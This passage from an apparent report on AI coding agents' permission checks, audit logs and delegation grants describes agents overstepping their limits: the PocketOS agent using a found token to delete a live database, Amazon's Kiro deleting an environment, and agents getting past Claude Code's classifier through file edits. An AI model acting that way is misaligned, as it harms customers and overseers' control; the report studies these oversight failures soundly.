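The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the FAA's observation about people who monitor automated systems. Some of it may also be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

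The 13.6% probably understates how well programmers protect their own work, because the testers had no project, customers or colleagues to lose through a careless approval. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the check would probably still do better than habitual clicking in real projects, though by an unknown margin.

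A person who approved commands as these testers did would add almost nothing to the check. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Someone who saw only two or three doubtful commands a day might do much better, but the study did not test this.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

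Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. This is better evidence about people's own projects than the tester study, but weaker evidence about cause, because users chose their modes and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual approval sessions, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes, for instance about what the user had wanted.

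Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, and it benefits when people let its agent work for longer. It did bring in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on examples Anthropic had never seen. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

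### Independent tests with vague requests

Two independent groups have tested the check on harder cases, in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete old files and branches for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later used the same requests with newer models in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

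| Test of Claude Code's check | Actions it should have stopped | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, March: real actions beyond the user's instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: vague requests, all changes | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: only changes that reached the classifier | 91 | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, November: vague requests | 24 | 54% |

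The tasks and software versions differ, so these figures do not form a trend. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

Of the 115 harmful changes that passed in the test, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could still cancel it by deleting the job's entry from a file in the project folder. The test environment made such edits more likely, because files there controlled the jobs and the usual commands were sometimes missing. Most software projects do not work that way, so the classifier is more fairly judged on the harmful changes it reviewed, of which it let through 70%.

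Yang and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested Claude Code and two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checks missed even more. Across the three, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved it. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the check blocked the same action.

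On the same recorded actions, adding a sentence about scope to every request cut the share of forbidden actions that Claude Code's check missed from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with these sentences, none proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a busy programmer would write less complete ones.

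It is debatable whether the check failed in these cases, since no reviewer can enforce an unstated limit. But the programmer often knows the limit, and one who read the prompt in manual mode could have recognised a colleague's files. Auto mode removes that opportunity. Writing the scope down first restores some of the lost control and gives investigators a record of what the delegator authorised.

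The check was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions three times with the original requests, it allowed 13, then 10, then 16. An investigator who replays a decision may therefore get a different result from the user's.

### What an approval in the log can prove

Organisations can choose to export logs of Claude Code's activity. Anthropic's documentation for exporting such logs from Cowork, a related product, shows what an entry for a permission decision can contain. The entry records the tool's name, the time, a sequence number and "accept" or "reject". It also records whether the decision came from a setting, a custom script or the user, and whether it was a single approval or a permanent one. A reader can therefore tell a person's click from a rule that the person wrote months earlier, which many logs do not allow. The listed sources do not include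 the classifier, so the source field alone would not show that an automated check had made the decision.

Nothing in such an entry shows whether the user read the command. One way to estimate how much an approval is worth as evidence is to compare how often the reviewer approves harmless and dangerous commands:

R = (share of harmless commands approved) / (share of dangerous commands approved)

If R is 1, the reviewer approves harmless and dangerous commands equally often, so an approval is uninformative. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved harmless ones about as often as real users approve prompts in general, R is 97 / 86.4, or about 1.1. For the classifier, the August and March figures give 99.6 / 11, or about 9. On Yang and colleagues' vague requests, R falls to 63 / 54, or about 1.2. These rough numbers combine different groups and software versions.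 They suggest that a tired person's approval is almost no evidence that a command was safe, and that the classifier's approval is not much better if the user never stated the limits.

A log full of human approvals can therefore turn a programmer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the 143rd command of an afternoon deletes a customer's data, the log will show who approved it. That person bears some of the blame, because a permission prompt, unlike a car heading for a lorry, waits for an answer. But the approval is better evidence that they could have stopped the command than that they decided to run it. A user who no longer reads the prompts hardly meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. An employer who expects hundreds of approvals a day shares some of the responsibility, and so does a vendor that keeps relying on prompts after its own data has shown how people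 treat them.

Auto mode gives part of the control to the vendor. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and the default list of blocked actions, sets the limits of three and 20 blocks, and can change the classifier's model from its own servers. Users and their employers can add rules and name the systems they trust. Updates can also change what the check allows. Versions before 2.1.203, for example, blocked any direct push to a project's main branch, but newer versions normally allow it. A useful control record would therefore include the Claude Code version, the classifier's model, the rules in force and the verdict.

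The reasons for a verdict are harder to obtain, because in most sessions since version 2.1.208 the agent has received only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Outsiders cannot easily examine the check either. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, notes that Anthropic has not released the check's source code or offered it as a separate system, so the researchers had to test it inside Claude Code. Like Tesla with its crash data, Anthropic controls much of the evidence about failures it may have to answer for.

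More control should bring more responsibility, particularly when the vendor also chooses the default. Jeroen Vonk, a Dutch practitioner who had switched auto mode on in June, wrote that any failure at the time "was on me". He saw the August change of default differently, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it (Vonk 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*).

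Anthropic can reply that it shows users a notice, lets them return to manual approval with one keyboard shortcut, and warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. In March it described the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". That warning is fair, but Tesla's manual also told drivers where not to use Autosteer, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. Anthropic's position is stronger than Tesla's in one respect, because Anthropic has published evidence that its default is safer than what most users were doing before.

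The user is still responsible for a good deal. *Ajar* found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for the action was in the user's own message, so a person who explicitly orders something harmful cannot count on the check to refuse. The user or employer also decides what the agent can reach. Willison responded to Anthropic's figures by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If a check misses one dangerous command in nine, the missed commands will do little damage on a computer that holds only test data, but they could do a great deal on one that holds the password to a company's live database.

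## Two agent accidents under human credentials: PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. The agent used a credential it had found, which its user had created for another purpose. In December 2025 an Amazon agent called Kiro had reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of one of Amazon's cloud services. Both agents acted with a person's permissions, so the systems they reached could not distinguish their commands from that person's. Afterwards people disagreed about whether to blame the software, its user or whoever had allowed so much access.

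### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS used a coding tool called Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, and kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident on Saturday 25 April in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The deletion must have happened on Friday 24 April, because Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and described what customers were facing that Saturday morning. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also give 24 April, though many reports give the date of the post instead.

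The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. According to Crane, nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent needed an API token, a credential for giving commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and had not realised that it could also delete data.

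The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, a volume's identification number and the command "volumeDelete". Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

A person watching could hardly have stepped in. The accountants' institute ICAEW reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing. It would be more useful to know whether Cursor's settings required someone to approve commands before the agent ran them, but Crane's post leaves this out.

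Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database.

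Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. The 30 hours given in many reports is only the time that had passed when Crane published the post.

Railway had the data throughout, because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent's command had also marked these backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on Railway's screens, so Crane and the rental firms spent a weekend reconstructing the bookings.

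### What Railway could tell from the request

Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system honoured it as it would a typed command or an automatic script. That was the normal arrangement, and many customers' scripts depended on it. Most of what an investigator would want to know was on PocketOS's side:

| Field | What Railway received | What the request did not show |
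|---|---|---|
| Actor | A token that Crane had created | That an agent was using it |
| Authority | Access to everything in the account | That Crane had meant the token only for web addresses |
| Action | Delete one volume | That the agent's task concerned the staging environment |
| Software | A request from curl, a common tool for sending web requests | Which coding tool and language model had written it |
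| Who could have intervened | Nothing | Who was watching, and whether Cursor needed approval |

The token was on the user's computer, and the agent probably sent the request from there too, so the network address would not have distinguished the agent from the user either.

A similar deletion happened eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to fix a fault by deleting one of two volumes with the same command, and picking the one with the production data. The customer wrote "I deleted", so this was apparently a person's mistake. Railway would have received the same kind of request in both cases, so a record of the request is no evidence of whether a person or an agent acted.

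Railway keeps an audit log. In Railway's *Feedback*, the post that announced it, the company told customers that they would "know who made the change". The documentation page *Audit logs* lists three types of actor: a user, Railway's staff and Railway's own automated system. An agent with a customer's token fits none of them well. Railway has not published its entry for the PocketOS deletion, but the log would presumably have attributed the deletion to a user. That would correctly identify the account but would not prove that the account's owner had acted.

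Some other hosts make finer distinctions. Modal's *Audit Logs* describes a system that distinguishes users, "service users" (identities for programs), and permissions that a user has granted to an outside application. Customers can search for every volume deletion that did not come from a service user. This would have helped PocketOS only if the agent had used its own identity, because an agent that uses a person's token would appear in Modal's log as that person.

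The same thing can happen on a programmer's own computer. After an agent deleted a user's documents folder, Cursor's staff explained in the forum thread *Critical incident* that any command the agent is allowed to run on Windows runs "with your user permissions" anywhere on the disk. Cursor's protection for files outside the project covered only the agent's editing tools, not commands such as "delete this folder".

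### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had run a destructive command without permission. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines called it a confession. Such replies are not unusual. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September another agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

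The agent's reply is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model generates text by continuing the text it already has. When the agent replied, that text would have included its instructions, the commands it had run and Crane's question, which implied that it had done something terrible. An apology that lists the broken rules one by one is a likely continuation, whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. Unless the agent had written down its reasons beforehand, it could only infer them from the transcript, as any other reader could. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that studies have found AI agents behaving sycophantically toward their users. Futurism warned that Crane's account as a whole relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

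The session's log should show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked it to delete something, as described in its reply. But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which a log can't confirm. If it did assume this, it misjudged how far its command would reach. Otherwise, it might have deleted the volume even if the volume had been clearly labeled as holding live data, which would be a much worse fault.

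The agent's confession may also have been too broad. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a common version control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the deletion obviously violated the purpose of the rule but not its wording. This could matter in establishing whether Cursor's instructions were inadequate or the model ignored them.

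Courts hear human witnesses even though people also make up reasons after the fact, but a human witness remembers at least some of what they were thinking and can be punished for lying. When a user reported another loss in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, Cursor's staff asked for a different kind of evidence: the conversation's ID, the exact command and whether the agent could run commands without approval.

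An investigator could also run the same task many times on a harmless copy of PocketOS's system. If the agent deleted the volume in most runs but stopped when the volume's name included the word "production", that would support the claim that the agent had misunderstood. The test would show only what the agent tends to do, so it could not establish what happened on that Friday.

### Who answered for the deletion

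At least four parties had some control over the conditions that led to the deletion:

| Party | What it controlled | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it kept the token and what the agent could reach | "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer" |
| Cursor | The agent's instructions and approval settings | Journalists found no statement |
| Anthropic | The language model | Journalists found no statement |
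| Railway | The tokens, the delete command and the backups | A "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions |

PC Gamer's *Here we go again* includes Crane's admission. Cooper made the remark about a rogue AI to ABC News, which had also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware still had not seen a response from either company after the recovery, according to its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

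Crane mostly blamed the vendors. In reply to a critic, he asked whether a driver who had paid for airbags would be at fault if the car turned out to have none. The comparison fits Cursor quite well, because its documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production systems. Crane was also right that a paragraph of instructions cannot be the only protection, because a model may not follow it.

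The comparison is weaker against Railway, because its documentation had warned of the danger. Crane quoted a page stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to a staff reply in antjanlaban's forum thread, the API documentation also stated that the delete command was permanent. But a warning in a manual was not enough to clear Tesla, and Railway had a better safeguard available. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but those who used the API did not.

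Railway also knew about this difference. Crane reports that Cooper first responded to the accident by saying it "1000% shouldn't be possible". But less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had publicly told antjanlaban that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and deleted volumes immediately. Cooper may not have seen that exchange. Railway had not yet changed the behaviour when the accident happened.

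Crane and Railway disagreed about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power because customers could not restrict them. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from a token for the whole account down to one for a single project and environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest. Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious. A project token limits where its holder can act, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that it limits which commands the holder can use. If Crane needed to manage web addresses for the live service, even a token for that project alone might have let its holder delete the live database.

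No one involved seems to have met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because no one had all the knowledge it requires. Crane had put the agent to work but did not know what the token allowed. Railway's engineers knew that, but not that an agent could reach the token. Cursor and Anthropic knew that agents sometimes exceed their instructions but did not know about the file on Crane's computer. Still, each of them could have prevented the accident alone, so at least some of them can fairly be held responsible. The largest shares of responsibility probably belong to PocketOS, for leaving the token within the agent's reach, and to Railway, for making an irreversible deletion so easy. Cursor's share depends heavily on the approval setting, which nobody has published.

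The rental firms had no say in any of this. Crane wrote on the Saturday that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but after the recovery he talked about working with Railway to improve its tools.

### The interruption at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, citing four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, they said, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's first replies.

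According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although AWS normally required it.

Amazon published a rebuttal. It called the interruption "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that any developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. Much of the story is common ground, and the two sides disagree mainly about how to describe it:

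| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | A system that customers used | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one region |
| How long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence that AI tools were involved |
| Permissions | Kiro had the operator's | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
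| Second approval | The engineers did not need one | Amazon made peer review compulsory afterwards |
| Another incident | One involving Amazon Q Developer, a different AI tool | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

Amazon made the event look small by saying in its published statement that the interruption affected one of 39 regions around the world. In the version it sent to The Decoder, it said one of two in mainland China. Both figures are correct. Amazon also said that the interruption had not affected storage, computing or databases, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The accident was much smaller than the one at PocketOS, at least for customers.

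Amazon's denial of a second incident does not rule out that Amazon Q Developer caused some trouble. Several employees had told the Financial Times about a second incident, and a senior one said that "at least two production outages" had already occurred. Amazon initially replied that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was false. Amazon's statements could both be true if something went wrong with a system that AWS's customers never use.

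Amazon reviews its failures through an internal process called Correction of Error. The Financial Times reported that a review of this interruption existed, but Amazon has not published it. The review might show whether Kiro asked for permission, as Amazon says it does by default, whether the engineer saw the word "delete" before agreeing, and who had set up the role with too many permissions. Without it, outsiders have to weigh the account of anonymous employees against that of Amazon, which sells Kiro.

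### "User error" and "AI error"

If the Financial Times is right about Kiro's choice, the interruption depended on three things: the engineer's role allowed the deletion, the agent chose to delete, and nobody else had to approve it. Amazon's label and a headline about a rogue AI can both be accurate, since the first describes the permissions and the second describes the choice. But Amazon's "not AI" does not follow from the permissions being wrong.

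Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer would have been about as likely to do it. An engineer asked to change a live service would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment, but that is a guess. Comparing the error rates of people and agents at similar tasks would be a better test. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had found no evidence that AI tools made errors more likely. If Amazon's systems recorded Kiro's actions under the engineers' names, however, such evidence would be hard to collect, because some of the agents' mistakes would be counted as people's.

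The labels also suited the companies that chose them. Railway's chief executive spoke of a customer's rogue AI, which drew attention away from Railway's delete command. Amazon, which made the agent, pointed to the user. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and does not mention the token. When the agent and the user share an identity, the technical record gives little reason to prefer one label to another.

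"User error" is an odd description of Amazon's case, because the user was an Amazon employee running an Amazon tool with permissions from Amazon. The company is just as responsible to its customers whether it blames the user or the AI. The distinction matters more to the engineer, who could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week and were closely tracking adoption. An employer that presses its staff to delegate work to an agent should be held responsible for the access it gives to both the staff and the agent.

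### What the companies changed

Railway and Amazon both made further accidents less likely or less harmful, in different ways:

| Company | Change | Effect in a similar accident |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours | The customer can undo them |
| Railway | Deletion of the backups also waits | The backups stay visible |
| Railway | A review of the screens for creating tokens | The customer may choose narrower access |
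| Amazon | Compulsory peer review for access to production systems | A second person can refuse |
| Amazon | Staff training | Hard to judge without details |

Cooper said that Railway was also working with Crane on possible further improvements, all of which were in development before the accident. Responding to sungkhum's post on its forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirmed that the grace period now covered the command the agent had used.

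The delay is probably the most useful of these changes, because it works no matter who sends the command and does not depend on anyone understanding what went wrong. PocketOS discovered its loss within minutes, so the delay would have given it almost two days to reverse the deletion. But the delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes. An agent that deletes the records in a database, or fills it with wrong entries, would not trigger it.

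Peer review checks the decision itself and records the name of a second person who agreed to it. Its value depends on that person reading the request, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives some reason to doubt that they will. But a colleague reviewing one change to a live system will probably take more care than a programmer answering their hundredth approval prompt.

None of these changes would let an investigator determine whether a person or an agent had acted. Railway also recommends a separate connection for agents. The user signs in with a browser and selects the projects the agent may access, and no token is left on the disk. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent caused its damage with a credential it had found elsewhere, and a safe connection does not remove old tokens from a user's files.

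A newer Railway product again makes it harder to tell an agent's actions from the customer's. It gives each customer a virtual computer on which coding agents can keep working after the customer disconnects. Railway's *Cloud agents* documentation says that each agent runs "signed in as you", with the customer's existing credentials. If an agent deletes a volume while the customer is asleep, the audit log may well record the deletion under the customer's name.

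## Signed delegation for AI agents: identity, limits and payment mandates

Railway could not distinguish PocketOS's agent from the company's founder because the agent used a token the founder had created. A common proposal is to give each agent its own identity instead of having it use a person's credentials. The agent would also carry a grant, a signed statement in which a named person allows it to do certain things until a certain time.

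*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how existing internet standards could let any service an agent contacts verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed.

### Why ordinary sign-in does not fit agents

People already delegate to software through a standard called OAuth 2.0. For example, a traveller can use it to let a calendar service read their airline bookings without giving the service their airline password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth 2.0, lets an identity provider such as Google confirm to other services who a user is.

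According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is there to give consent and that there is a single handover from one program to one service. An agent that works overnight and delegates work to other agents breaks both assumptions. People then tend to give the agent a copy of their own token or a permanent key with broad permissions, either of which makes it hard to establish who acted. Newer extensions solve parts of the problem. One lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one that made it, and another exchanges the user's token for a new one so that the agent doesn't have to impersonate the user.

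### The agent's identity and the fields of a grant

South and colleagues keep OAuth and OpenID Connect but add two tokens to the one people already use to sign in. An agent-ID token describes the agent, and a delegation token links the agent to the user and specifies what the agent may do. The agent-ID token builds on work by Chan and colleagues, who proposed identifiers for individual instances, or running copies, of AI systems. The model's name alone would not identify an instance, because thousands of instances of the same model may be working for different people at once.

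The agent-ID token can contain only a number, or it can also describe what the agent can and cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it diagnoses the patient without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the agent had used a token that listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

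Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a weekend in Vienna for no more than €400. The grant might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What a service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number | G-7041 | Which log entries belong together |
| Delegator | Reference to the traveller's ID token | Whom the agent acts for |
| Agent | Reference to the agent-ID token | Whether this is the right agent |
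| Purpose | A weekend in Vienna | Whether the request makes sense |
| Permitted actions | Book trains and hotels | Whether the action is in scope |
| Limit | €400 in total | Whether the price is in scope |
| Valid | Monday 09:00 to Friday 18:00 | Whether the grant has expired |
| Further handovers | Two at most | Whether the agent may hire another |
| Withdrawal | An address to query | Whether the traveller has cancelled the grant |
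| Logging | An address for reports | Where to report what the agent did |
| Signature | The traveller's | Whether anyone has altered the grant |

Most of these fields come from South and colleagues' description of the delegation token. The grant number and the limit on handovers are additions that help when several agents are involved.

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key secret and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it.

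*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates owning an agent from delegating to it. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires, but Alice is still the agent's accountable owner. This distinction is useful to investigators who need to find who is accountable for an agent that acted after its permission expired.

### From sign-in to withdrawal

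The Vienna booking would go through these steps:

1. The traveller signs in with an identity provider.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider, so that other services can look it up. The company that supplies the agent could do this automatically.
3. The traveller reviews the limits and signs the grant, which goes to the agent.
4. The agent presents the grant to a railway's booking service and uses its own secret key to prove that it is the agent named there.
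5. The service checks the signatures and the dates, asks whether the traveller has withdrawn the grant, and compares the ticket with the limits.
6. If everything is in order, the service sells the ticket and logs the grant number, the agent, the action and the price. Otherwise it refuses and logs the refusal.
7. The traveller withdraws the grant once the trip is booked, or lets it expire.

The service enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone tricks it. The log identifies both the agent and the traveller, which Railway's log could not do. However, the arrangement protects the traveller only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that finds a card number in a file could use that instead, as PocketOS's agent did with the token it found.

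Someone also has to turn a request like "book me a nice weekend" into limits a computer can check. South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the rules, which the user then corrects and approves. In their example, a user lets an agent work on one project's directories but not on any financial folders, and the model lists the directories this covers. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because ordinary software can enforce those reliably. Limits on tasks are harder to define, and plain-language limits are too vague to rely on alone.

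They acknowledge that users may overlook mistakes in the translation and that hostile text could influence the model that drafts the rules. Rules can also become outdated, for instance when someone adds a new financial folder. But Claude Code's users rejected plans for whole tasks far more often than they rejected individual permission prompts, so people may well read a single grant of permission more carefully than the hundredth prompt.

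### Three agents and 400 euros

The travel agent, meaning the software that the traveller hired, buys train tickets for €210. It then hires a hotel agent with a limit of €150, and the hotel agent hires a booking agent that belongs to another company. Each grant is narrower than the one before:

| | Travel agent | Hotel agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by | Traveller | Travel agent | Hotel agent |
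| Run by | Travel company | Travel company | Booking company |
| Limit | €400 | €150 | €120 |
| May buy | Trains and hotels for one weekend | Two nights in a Vienna hotel | Two nights in one named hotel, refundable |
| Expires on Friday | 18:00 | 15:00 | 14:30 |
| May hire another agent | Yes | Yes | No |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would prohibit agents from passing on more permission than they had and require services to validate the whole chain of delegation. A hotel that checked only the last grant would know that the hotel agent had authorised the booking, but not whether it had the authority to do so.

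Narrowing each grant is not enough to protect the budget. If the travel agent also hired a restaurant agent with a limit of €150, both new limits would be well below €400. But together with the train tickets, the total could reach €510. The travel agent must therefore also keep to

s + g₁ + g₂ + … ≤ L

where s is the amount already spent, g₁, g₂ and so on are the limits of the grants still open, and L is the original limit. With the hotel agent alone, the sum is €360. Somebody has to keep this running total, and a hotel that sees only its own booking cannot do it.

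Withdrawal causes a similar problem. If the traveller cancels the trip at 14:00, a hotel that checks the whole chain will find that the first grant is no longer valid and refuse the booking. A hotel that checks only the expiry time of the last grant may accept the booking until 14:30.

### When two companies' logs disagree

On Friday afternoon the booking agent reserves a room for €145. The traveller cancels the trip and learns that the room is non-refundable. The two companies compare their logs:

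| | Travel company's log | Booking company's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time of request | 13:02 | 14:02 |
| Request | Refundable room, up to €120 | Any room, up to €150 |
| Reference | Grant G-7041 | Order 5583 |
| Customer | The traveller | The travel company |
| Result | Room booked | Room booked for €145, non-refundable |

The price is within the traveller's and the hotel agent's limits, but not the booking agent's. The entries have no common reference number, so it is hard to tell whether the hour's difference is due to time zones or the entries describe two different requests. The hotel agent may have described the limits in plain language and lent the booking agent its own €150 credential, in which case the booking company could fairly argue that it stayed within the authority it received. Hash chaining would not help, because each company could keep an unbroken chain of its own version.

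A signed grant would settle most of this. If the booking company has a grant for €150 with the hotel agent's valid signature, the travel company has to explain why its agent signed it. If the booking company can produce only the grant for €120, it exceeded its authority. The PROV data model could represent the same chain of handovers, but the signatures are evidence that the handovers took place.

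South and colleagues also suggest a way to catch the misunderstanding before anyone spends money. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent from another organisation for financial data. The accounting agent first replies with its interpretation of the permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the project-management agent or the user approves it. In the Vienna case, the reply "any room, up to €150" would have revealed the mistake. The method depends on the other company enforcing the limits it has agreed to, and South and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail.

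The grant could also affect who is liable. Under agency law, which covers people who act for others, a person can be bound by a deal that their agent had no authority to make, if the other side reasonably believed the agent had it. South and colleagues argue that verifiable grants would reduce the need to rely on appearances. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one fails to follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A company that skipped an agreed check of the grant might therefore have to bear the loss.

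### Can responsibility be handed over too?

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind define delegation as allocating a task along with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Both sides must also have clear roles and limits, and a way to establish trust.

A signed grant can transfer authority to software, but responsibility and accountability are harder to transfer. The hotel agent cannot pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and its explanation of a mistake may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's "confession". South and colleagues recall that Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its online chatbot had told a customer, but the judge held the airline responsible. The definition makes more sense when one company hands a task to another, because the booking company, unlike its software, can accept responsibility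 for finding a refundable room.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks lack satisfactory ways to assign liability, and they warn that responsibility can become too diffuse to locate. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. A small misunderstanding can pass down a whole chain of agents if each instruction falls within the receiving agent's zone. Suppose the traveller had asked for a quiet hotel near the station, but the travel agent passed on only "near the station" and the hotel agent passed on only the price. The booking agent might then choose a room above a nightclub, even though every agent stayed within its limits.

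As a remedy, they propose that agents question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, or ask a person. This would probably catch some mistakes, but too many questions would bring back approval fatigue. They also recommend dividing a task until somebody can check the result of each part, and agreeing in advance on progress reports, penalties and compensation for cancelled work. They accept that for short, low-risk tasks the overhead of these precautions can exceed the value of the task.

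### What the user signs in a payment mandate

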